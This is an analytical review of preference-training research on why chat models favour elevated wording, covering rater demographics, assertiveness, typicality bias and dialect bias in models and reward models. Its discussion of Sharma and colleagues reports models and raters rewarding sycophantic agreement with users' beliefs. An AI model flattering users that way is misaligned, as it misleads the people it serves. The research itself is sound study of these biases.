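Target usage may also differ between countries. A text with too many elevated verbs for an editor in New York might be about right for a headteacher in Nairobi. Whether a model overshoots therefore depends on whose skilled writers set the standard. Calling a model hypercorrect because it exceeds American usage assumes that American usage is the target. Ugwuanyi's main complaint is that people make this assumption without noticing it.

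Raters may also be unable to follow their own taste. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with data workers in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States, who felt constrained by strict quality instructions based on Western norms. If a Nigerian rater works under guidelines written in California, their choices may reflect the guidelines more than their own taste.

### Who does the rating now

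The debate about "delve" concerns low-paid workers in a few countries, but raters have since become more varied. The companies with the leading models publish little about their raters, so the best descriptions come from open datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for one such dataset. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also hiring specialists at the time.

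Specialist raters may already use the register they reward. A food chemist who prefers the answer with "fermentation" to the one with "eats the sugar" is choosing a word that food chemists use every day. Raters with degrees have also spent years reading and writing academic prose, so their own writing is probably closer to a chat model's than the general public's is. But specialists judged only part of the data. Nearly half of Nvidia's 40,000 comparisons were on general subjects, for which raters had to meet lower entry requirements.

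Many raters are now AI models. Wang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 chose the better answers for two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, although it is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. An AI judge has no social standing, but it does have its own usage, which a researcher can measure by asking it to answer the same questions. If it mostly picks answers that read like its own, it isn't rewarding a register above its own. The elevated style would then persist because one generation of models favours it in the next.

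Feedback Forensics, a web application for analysing preference data, includes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers. Four people and GPT-4-based judges judged each pair, so human and AI preferences can be compared directly. If the AI judges chose the more formal answer more often than the people did, a model trained on the AI judges' choices would end up more formal than people want, even if no human rater preferred formal answers.

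### Comparing what raters write with what they choose

No study seems to have compared the same raters' writing with their choices. The closest studies ask people how similar a text feels to their own style. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people talked with a dialogue system and then rated it. The more its style seemed to resemble their own, the more they liked the conversation (the correlation was 0.75 for empathetic conversations and 0.67 for informative ones). If they judged the similarity accurately, this counts against the idea that raters want a grander register than they use. But Labov's New Yorkers tended to believe that they spoke in the way they approved of, and someone who has enjoyed a conversation may likewise decide that the system talks like them.

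Two other studies concern text that people would send under their own name. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) said they were more likely to use a text if they thought it matched their style. Those in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) generally preferred workplace messages that sounded like them, although one described choosing the "safe" or "corporate thing to do". People who want their messages to colleagues to sound like them may well still want an explanation of yeast to sound like a chemist wrote it.

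A direct test would need both kinds of evidence from each rater. First, raters would write ten answers of about 200 words each to everyday questions, such as why dough rises, for a stranger who wants to know. They would get notes on the facts, so that lack of knowledge didn't limit what they wrote, and they would not use a chat model. Skilled writers from the raters' countries would answer the same questions to establish target usage.

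Some weeks later, the raters would judge answers to other questions. Each answer would have five versions with the same facts and length, containing 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 elevated verbs (0 to 20 per thousand words). A rater who saw each of the ten possible pairings of versions ten times would make 100 comparisons, with each version appearing in 40 of them.

Finally, the raters would take a written version of Labov's insecurity index. For each of eighteen word pairs, such as "shows" and "underscores", they would mark which word they think is better in an answer and which they normally write. Unlike Labov, the researchers could check the second choice against what the rater had written.

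The figures below are invented, for three imaginary raters. Suppose the skilled writers used 5 elevated verbs per thousand words.

| Invented figures | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated verbs per thousand words in own answers | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Comparisons won by the version with 0 per thousand | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Version with 5 | 65% | 40% | 45% |
| Version with 10 | 55% | 55% | 60% |
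| Version with 15 | 45% | 70% | 65% |
| Version with 20 | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Mismatches on the index, out of 18 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Rater A writes plainly and prefers slightly more polished text, at the level of the skilled writers. Rater B writes just as plainly but prefers text with three times as many elevated verbs as the skilled writers use, and has a high insecurity score. The hypothesis describes Rater B. Rater C prefers the same version as B but also writes that way, and has hardly any mismatches, as one might expect of someone with Olang's schooling. Models trained on B's and C's choices could turn out much the same, even though the two raters had different reasons for choosing.

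Real results would be noisier. A rater who normally uses 2 elevated verbs per thousand words might use anywhere from one to eight in ten answers by chance. A version's share of wins over 40 comparisons has a standard error of about 8 points, so B's apparent preference for 15 over 20 could also be chance. The researchers would need a few hundred raters and a model that pools their data. They should also test whether insecure raters' choices exceed target usage, not just the raters' own. Someone who writes one way and thinks another way is better will tend both to score high on the index and to choose answers unlike their own, so a link between the two would be almost true by definition.

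The same study could test the comparison with attention to speech. It would tell a random half of the raters that an employer would review their choices, and ask the rest to pick the answer they would rather receive. If the first group preferred more elevated verbs, that would help explain why crowd workers and Reddit users differ.

### What existing data could show

PRISM, Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and *compar:IA* all contain some of the raters' own writing, mostly prompts they typed themselves. Comparing the number of elevated verbs in these prompts and in the chosen answers could easily produce a large gap, but that alone would not show that raters reward a register they do not use.

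Prompts are a poor baseline, however. People write differently when they request something than when they explain it, and even a professor may type "why does dough rise" without a capital letter. Many prompts are too short to contain an elevated verb, and others include text the user pasted from elsewhere. Some datasets also make it impossible to follow an individual. *Compar:IA* requires no account, so nobody can link a visitor's votes from one session to the next. The raters in HelpSteer3-Preference didn't write the prompts, which Nvidia took from collections of other people's conversations.

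Raters' explanations of their choices are more promising. Nvidia's raters had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, without using a chat model. Community Alignment includes explanations for some comparisons, along with rater identifiers and education levels. In one example that Movva and colleagues print, the chosen answer describes a neighbourhood as "home to a variety of artisanal shops", and the rater's explanation begins "I love the idea of an alternative lifestyle". The rater's sentence is plainer than the description. But the rater was explaining a preference, not writing a travel guide, and since one model wrote all four answers in much the same style, the rater may have had no plainer description to choose.

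OpenAI may already have better data. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 had also written example answers for it, so their own usage could be measured in writing done for a similar purpose. If OpenAI kept a record of who wrote and who ranked what, it could check whether each contractor chose answers in a more elevated register than the ones they wrote. Because the ranked answers also differed in content, this would show whether there was a gap but not what caused it.

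## Are raters judging status, or usefulness and accuracy?

OpenAI's contractors could have had at least four reasons to choose an answer with "liberates" over one with "gives off". They may have thought the word sounded like that of an educated person, whose status they respected. They may have taken it as a sign that the writer knew chemistry and that the answer was probably right. They may have found it easy to understand because they were used to reading it in explanations. Or OpenAI may have asked for a professional tone in its guidelines, although it asked for clear language in the published version.

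If status is the reason, raters are rewarding something of no use to the person who asked the question. The other explanations are compatible with wanting a helpful and accurate answer. They also lead to different predictions about pairs of answers that contain the same facts:

| Why raters prefer elevated wording | If they can check the facts | If the wording is rare or hard to read | If guidelines ask for plain words |
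|---|---|---|---|
| It signals status | Preference remains | Remains, if the words sound educated | Weakens at most |
| It suggests competence | Shrinks or disappears | Remains, if the words suggest expertise | Weakens at most |
| It is familiar and easy to process | Remains | Reverses | Remains for familiar wording |
| Guidelines ask for it | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same rater. When Labov's listeners matched voices to jobs, they could have been thinking of a speaker's social standing, her ability, or what an employer would think of her. Elevated language is a fair cue to competence only if elevated answers are right more often. It can also stop helping raters once a model has learned to use a chemist's vocabulary in every answer.

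### Confident answers and their errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects raters. Five models from 2023 summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. In four versions of the test, a hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use long words and technical terms like an expert, or to use short words as if talking to a child. A fifth version had no such instruction.

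Native English speakers on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, judged the resulting 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third scored how assertive and how complex each answer was. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity.

Different people gave the scores, so these correlations can't come from individual raters who score everything high. But they don't show that raters liked the tone itself, since good answers may also seem more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause, and they had smaller effects. Asking for assertive or complex language raised the quality scores only slightly.

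The cautious instruction produced the worst-rated answers, but many of them deserved their low ratings. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. The share of answers that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Raters who marked these answers down were judging usefulness, whatever they thought of the tone.

The error counts are more revealing. The researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate how many really contained factual errors. These are the results with refusals left out:

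| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by raters | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters missed most of the errors under every instruction except the cautious one. They were told to look facts up, but they earned only 60p to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than three minutes on the task.

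Assertiveness misled the raters. They found less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers. The raters found errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at only 9% of it in assertive ones. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

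Complexity didn't have this effect. The raters' error counts hardly changed, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones. A rater who favoured complex answers would therefore have ended up with slightly more accurate ones. This is only weak evidence that elevated prose is a fair sign of competence, because the researchers' percentages correspond to about 15 errors in 60 simple answers and 11 in 59 complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining something as if to a child may also introduce oversimplifications that a careful checker counts as errors.

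Hosking and colleagues also report that raters overlooked more repetition in complex answers. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of complex answers and 1.7% of simple ones, while the raters found it in 3.2% and 0.3%. But the raters noticed about a fifth of the repetition in both kinds of answer. Complex language seems to have made the models repeat themselves more, without making the repetition harder to notice.

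The remaining worry is that complex answers also tend to sound assertive. Raters found the answers in simple language both less complex and less assertive. If elevated prose usually sounds confident, people will often trust it more for that reason, even if the long words themselves don't mislead anyone. The researchers also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in many other ways.

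Hosking and colleagues use the sociolinguistic idea of language ideology to explain why style might affect judgements of truth. Language ideologies are beliefs that link ways of speaking with kinds of people, such as the belief that someone with a certain accent is clever or trustworthy. They expected complex language to make a writer seem intelligent, and so to make the content seem true. Their results support this for a confident tone but not for complex words. The difference matters because a plain answer can sound as confident as an elevated one.

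The experiment also counts against the idea that raters merely follow instructions. Those who scored overall quality could use "whatever criteria you think are important", so they had not been told to favour assertive or complex answers. Lambert makes a similar point about flattery, which raters reward although it is not among the criteria developers think to give them. Instructions do influence judgements, though. Raters who had first checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. A guideline favouring plain words might therefore weaken raters' preference for elevated prose, even if guidelines did not cause that preference.

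### Authority and rare words in real preference data

The hidden instructions made answers differ more in tone than they usually would. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied ordinary training data, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 24 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and writing quality. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal.

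The features predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. An increase of that size, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.24.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though authoritativeness was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Sharma and colleagues defined authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful ones that may lack nuance. They treated truthfulness and informativeness as separate features, so raters seem to have favored an authoritative tone even between equally accurate answers. This depends on how well GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful. If GPT-4 and the raters noticed different errors, the analysis could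 mistake some of the raters' preference for accuracy for a preference for authority.

The list also included "higher reading age", which GPT-4 judged by the use of rare and obscure words. This is the closest of the 24 features to prestigious vocabulary, but Sharma and colleagues don't single it out as an important predictor. Their discussion, like Hosking and colleagues' results, emphasizes sounding sure more than using grand words.

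In another experiment in the same paper, crowd workers who had no internet access to check facts chose between two answers to someone who had stated a misconception. One answer corrected it and explained why, while the other agreed with it persuasively. Most people preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise, as measured by how probable Claude 2 rated it. The competence explanation predicts this pattern, because people have to rely more on how an answer sounds when they don't know the subject. However, the persuasive answers weren't necessarily written in elevated language, and they differed from the corrections in content.

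### When long words lose, and when they win

Outside AI, the best-known experiments on this question found that long words made a poor impression. Daniel Oppenheimer surveyed 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), he tested whether this works.

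Oppenheimer took six personal statements from applications to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and said how confident they were. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to 7 (certain admission), the originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

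A thesaurus can easily supply words that don't quite fit, so Oppenheimer tried two other methods. In one, students read a paragraph by Descartes in either a simpler or a more complex published translation. They judged the author more intelligent after reading the simpler one, whether or not they knew it was Descartes. In the other, he used the thesaurus to replace long words in the abstract of a sociology dissertation with shorter ones. The average rating of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7, although clumsy replacements should have made the abstract worse.

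None of these three experiments is strong on its own. The published test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05, slightly weaker than Oppenheimer reports, although the trend across the three versions in the first experiment does pass the usual significance threshold. The experiments are more persuasive together, because they used three different methods and got the same result.

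Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, or how easily people take in a text. Readers who struggle with a passage attribute the difficulty to the author. In a fourth experiment, an essay in a hard-to-read font also made its author seem less intelligent. But when low toner made the print faint and streaky, students rated the author as more intelligent than when the printing was normal. They could see why the essay was hard to read, and apparently overcorrected for that. Elevated prose might avoid lower ratings in a similar way, if raters blame the difficulty on chemistry instead of the writer.

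Teachers, by contrast, often reward rare words when they mark essays. Essays with a richer vocabulary generally get higher marks, but they tend to be better in other ways too, so the most useful studies change only the words. For her dissertation, Cristina Vögelin studied how linguistic features influence the way teachers in Switzerland and Germany mark secondary-school students' English essays. In an experiment, 37 trainee teachers in Switzerland gave essays better overall marks when researchers had made the vocabulary more varied and sophisticated.

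Raters don't always reward rarer words. When 14 raters marked two versions of a 347-word essay that differed only in how common about a quarter of the content words were, the average marks were almost the same. Their comments dealt mostly with other features. A sample this small could miss a modest effect, but the rarer words clearly didn't impress these raters much.

These results can be reconciled with Oppenheimer's because the readers had different tasks. A language teacher is supposed to assess vocabulary, and a student who uses a less common word correctly demonstrates it. The word is also unlikely to slow the teacher down. Oppenheimer's readers were judging an applicant or a scholar, and the long words were deliberately unnecessary. He warns that the results may not apply when a long word is the most precise one, or when experts read their own jargon. Experts find such words easy to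 read, and may take their absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

It can be hard to say when a grader is biased. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a dispute about length, which strongly influences graders. Some researchers regard length as part of writing competence, while others consider it a source of bias. Teachers also let one quality affect their judgement of another, for example by giving lower marks for content when the spelling is poor. Hosking and colleagues' raters similarly reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under the wrong question, although the question doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

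A rater comparing answers from a chat model should behave more like Oppenheimer's readers than like a language teacher, since the rater doesn't need to assess the model's vocabulary. Raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were unenthusiastic about jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. But a rater who has three minutes to judge an answer about yeast, and knows nothing about the subject, may mark it like a school essay. This may come naturally to raters who learned at school, as Marcus Olang did, that grander words earn more marks.

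### A taste for the familiar

The main rival to the status explanation is typicality bias. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters favour text that resembles what they have often read. They cite research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that fluent text, which is easy to process, seems truer and better. People also accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

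Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by how probable a text is for a base model. They write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness, π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under the base model, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how much raters care about typicality. If α is above zero, raters tend to prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

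To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far from zero given their margin of error of 0.07.

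If these weights are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the bias is small for any one pair. Suppose the tokens in one answer are on average 22% more probable than those in the other, a difference of 0.2 in mean log probability. The reward gap is then 0.57 × 0.2, or about 0.11, and the more typical answer wins 53% of the time.

Two equally correct answers may not be equally useful, however. One may be incomplete or badly organised, and a well-organised answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable. Length could also explain some of the preference, since raters often prefer longer answers. Tokens become easier to predict as a text goes on, so longer answers tend to look more typical on this measure. Some of the apparent preference for typicality could therefore be a preference for clarity or detail.

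If the bias is real, it has a consequence that differs from a taste for prestige. Zhang and colleagues show that ideal preference training with this reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model. Because γ is greater than 1, training exaggerates the base model's existing preferences. Suppose the plain answer about bread is three times as probable as the elevated one for the base model, and both are equally useful. With a γ of 2, the plain answer becomes nine times as probable. The estimated α doesn't reveal how strong this effect is in practice, since Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the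 whole answer.

Typicality bias alone can't make a rare word common. "Delves" was very rare in scientific abstracts before ChatGPT, so raters who prefer familiar words should have preferred almost any alternative. The bias could more easily explain "furthermore" and "crucial", which were already common in scientific writing and which chat models use even more. It also fits Parikh's finding that later training mostly strengthened the one-word answers that base models already favoured.

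Which wording is typical also depends on the context. The plain answer about bread would be typical of a chat between friends, but the elevated one might be more typical of the textbooks and encyclopedias where people usually read such explanations. A rater could then choose formal prose because explanations are usually written that way, without thinking about social status. We can't tell this reason from a taste for prestige by looking only at raters' choices, because the conventional wording for a genre is often prestigious too.

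A bias towards the typical is one of several influences on a model's style, and it does not always make the model's answers more uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied than the text they are meant to imitate, and that SFT can correct both too little variety and too much.

Model-edited science writing can help compare familiarity with prestige. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 researchers in natural language processing compared passages from their own field with versions edited by GPT-3.5. On average, the words in the edited versions were longer and learned later, but most were still widely known. Published papers changed in a similar way after ChatGPT's release, with "utilize" becoming more common relative to "use", and "comprehensive" relative to "good".

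The researchers preferred the edited versions most strongly for clarity, with an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.38, and for excitement, with 0.26. The effects were only 0.12 for authenticity and 0.10 for trustworthiness, and the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. If the longer words had worked by making the writer seem more authoritative, trustworthiness should have risen more. The edits apparently made the text easier to read despite the longer words, as Oppenheimer would expect when experts read familiar terms. But GPT-3.5 changed the grammar as well as the words, so the vocabulary may have contributed little.

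### Do raters have a preference to begin with?

All four explanations assume that raters prefer one style to the other before anyone asks them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion on, then answer differently months later. They also construct preferences on the spot from whatever they notice. For example, they may choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score when they rate each separately. Two raters may also both choose the more "helpful" answer when one means informative and the other emotionally supportive.

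Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only noise, removing these raters should have had little effect on the averages. But people disagree about harm more than about most things, and the researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

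Tests of style remove any such difference in quality. When two answers about bread contain identical facts, a rater has no practical reason to prefer either one but must still choose. A rater without an opinion may pick at random, which would bring the result closer to 50%, or may notice that one answer sounds more scientific and decide on the spot that this makes it better. In the second case, the experiment would have helped create the preference it measured. The same could happen in real preference training whenever two answers are about equally good.

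Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal what they are judging. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two model answers and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases, the person did not object.

One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Some other participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they had remembered something of it without noticing the switch.

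The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. The page showed only one answer, without the letter that had identified it, and people may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. The result does show that raters can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made. So a rater who says that an elevated answer was "more informative" may have chosen it for its tone, and one who admits to liking the tone may also be guessing. Stated attitudes can also conflict with choices. Five of the 20 researchers who compared science passages gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about model-written prose, although the ratings as a whole favoured the edited versions.

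To test why raters prefer elevated wording, researchers could tell half of them that a specialist had confirmed the facts in both answers. If only the other half preferred elevated wording, they were probably treating it as a sign of accuracy. Researchers could also vary the prestige and familiarity of words separately. "Assist" and "succour" are both grander than "help", but only "assist" is familiar to most people. Raters would judge each pair again some weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order, to show which preferences were stable. If they kept choosing "succour" even when they knew that both answers were correct, neither accuracy nor familiarity could explain the preference, and status would be the most likely remaining reason.

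## Do models and reward models favour the English of high-status groups?

Dialects offer a broader test of prestige than single words like "succour". African American English has its own consistent grammar and can express whatever standard American English can, but many Americans look down on it. In this dialect, the plain answer about bread might read: "Yeast eat the sugar in the dough and give off gas. The dough trap the gas and swell." Only four verb endings differ from the standard version. If judgements of quality follow social prestige, the dialect version should score lower, although it contains the same facts.

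### The same message in two varieties

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published the classic test of such judgements in 1960. In a matched-guise test, people hear the same passage in two accents or languages and answer questions about each speaker. Since the content is the same, any difference in their answers should reflect their attitudes to the groups that speak that way. Labov's test with the imaginary personnel managers applied the same idea to single sounds.

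Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test to language models. They took tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and paired them with translations into standard English. A model then had to complete a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be", and the researchers recorded the probability of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". For *n* translated pairs, the score of a word *x* is

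$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is a prompt with the African American English text and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the same prompt with its standard translation. A score of 0 means that the dialect made no difference on average. A score of 0.1 means that the word was typically about 11% more probable after African American English.

The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. No prompt in the dialect test mentioned race, yet the adjectives the models most associated with African American English were mostly negative. They associated it least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and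 62.1% when it was in standard English. These results combine tests on texts translated between the two dialects with tests on unrelated tweets, which also differ in topic, but Hofmann and colleagues report that the two kinds of test broadly agreed.

They also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5. When the prompt named African Americans, the average favourability of the adjectives most associated with them, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used their dialect without naming the group, the average was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which is not a significant change. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because GPT-3.5 had also been through SFT.

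Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) later came closer to isolating the effect of preference training in *Aligning to What?*. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B themselves, using DPO and two other preference methods on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of associations much, and neither did translating the training data into African American English. The pattern was less simple than in the older models, as Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Almost every model strongly associated African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects were unrelated in content, so the tweets' topics may explain part of that result. The researchers only had the resources for a light form of training that adjusts a small number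 of added weights, and heavier training might do more. Still, these experiments suggest that models' associations with dialect come mainly from pretraining text, and that raters have done little to strengthen or remove them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, including sophistication, intelligence and politeness. When shown one tweet at a time, the models rated African American English less favourably, and the gap grew when they were shown both versions together. Results for other versions of Llama were less consistent.

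Preference data also come from side-by-side comparisons, some now made by AI judges. These judges may therefore penalise a low-status variety more heavily than they would in an answer read alone, much as attention may affect human raters. However, the experiment measured what models inferred about the tweets, not which of two answers they would choose.

### Is it prestige or race?

African American English differs from standard English both in prestige and in the race of the people most associated with it, so a bias against it could reflect either. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text couldn't explain their results. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports bias against dialects that aren't associated with a racial minority,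 with mostly moderate to large effects when models compared writers of standard German with writers of dialect.

Comparing two Nigerian varieties of English can help separate the effects of race and prestige. Nigerian Standard English is the language of schools and institutions, while many people dismiss Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, rendered 260 sentences in both varieties and compared them with versions in African American and standard American English. They asked ten open models to judge the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "messy".

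All ten models associated Pidgin and African American English with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the models screened tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. Race alone can't explain why the two Nigerian varieties got such different results. The tenant result is the clearest sign in this research that a model can favour a prestigious variety as well as penalise a stigmatised one.

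The original sentences were casual tweets, and a language model produced the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them. The Nigerian Standard English versions may therefore have been more formal, and the models may have favoured formality in a tenant rather than Nigerian English itself. That would be closer to the hypothesis about chat models. The advantage also disappeared when the models judged a future roommate, so the tenant test, like Labov's scale of jobs, may capture only one kind of prestige.

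### How reward models score African American English

A model can rate a speaker poorly and still give the speaker's text a high score, so reward models need to be tested separately. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. Their main data come from RewardBench, a collection of questions that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. They removed the examples that contained computer code and translated the remaining 1,843 from what the paper calls White Mainstream English into what it calls African American Language. One set of rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other respelled words to reflect pronunciation.

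They also used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. In the table, positive effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) mean that the standard version got the higher reward.

| Comparison | Average over 17 reward models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Answers translated by rule | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Pairs written by people, with no question | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
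| Answers to a question in standard English | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Answers to a question in African American English | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 |

With the rule-based translations, every reward model favoured standard English, and many of the effects were large. With the pairs written by people, six favoured standard English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant difference.

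Mire and colleagues put more weight on the first result, because reward models normally score answers to questions, not tweets without context. But the RewardBench answers were translated from standard English into African American English, while the tweets were translated the other way. In both datasets the originals did better on average than the translations, though only barely for the tweets, so some of the apparent penalty for dialect may be a penalty for awkward translation. When African American English speakers with training in linguistics judged earlier output from the respelling rules, they rated its naturalness only 3.01 out of 5.

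Reward models favour answers in standard English even when the user writes in African American English. The last two rows of the table show that the advantage of standard English falls only from 0.62 to 0.57 when the question is in African American English. If reward models favoured the user's own dialect, the advantage should reverse. A model trained on these rewards would learn to reply in standard English whatever dialect the user wrote in, which fits the evidence that preference training makes models less likely to answer informal users informally.

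Users may want chatbots to use standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. People may prefer standard English from a chatbot because they expect a machine to speak a certain way, or dislike hearing it imitate their own speech, rather than because they look down on the dialect.

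The reward models' agreement with the original choices also fell after translation, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but in the translated version it preferred the answer "1234". A preference for prestigious language can't explain that mistake, because both answers to the translated question were in the same dialect. More likely, the model had been trained on too little African American English to judge it well. Mire and colleagues found very little text resembling the dialect in the preference data used to train these reward models.

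Unfamiliarity could also lower the scores of dialect answers directly. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how well nine base models predicted the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English. The average log probability per token was about 0.56 lower for African American English. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of typicality bias gives such a difference a weight of 0.57, so the reward gap would be 0.57 × 0.56, or about 0.32. The standard version would then win 58% of comparisons, even if no one cared about its prestige. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from different texts and partly different models, but it shows that unfamiliarity alone could produce a sizeable penalty.

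### A bias that changes direction

Yang tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 problems and found that they did not favour standard English in every subject, as they should have if they simply followed prestige. Each problem had a standard and an African American English version, followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten models gave the answer a significantly different score depending on the dialect of the question. Averaged over all ten, answers scored 0.43 higher after standard English in programming problems, but 0.08 lower in logic and 0.14 lower in planning. The difference in mathematics was not significant. All the effects were small relative to the spread of the scores.

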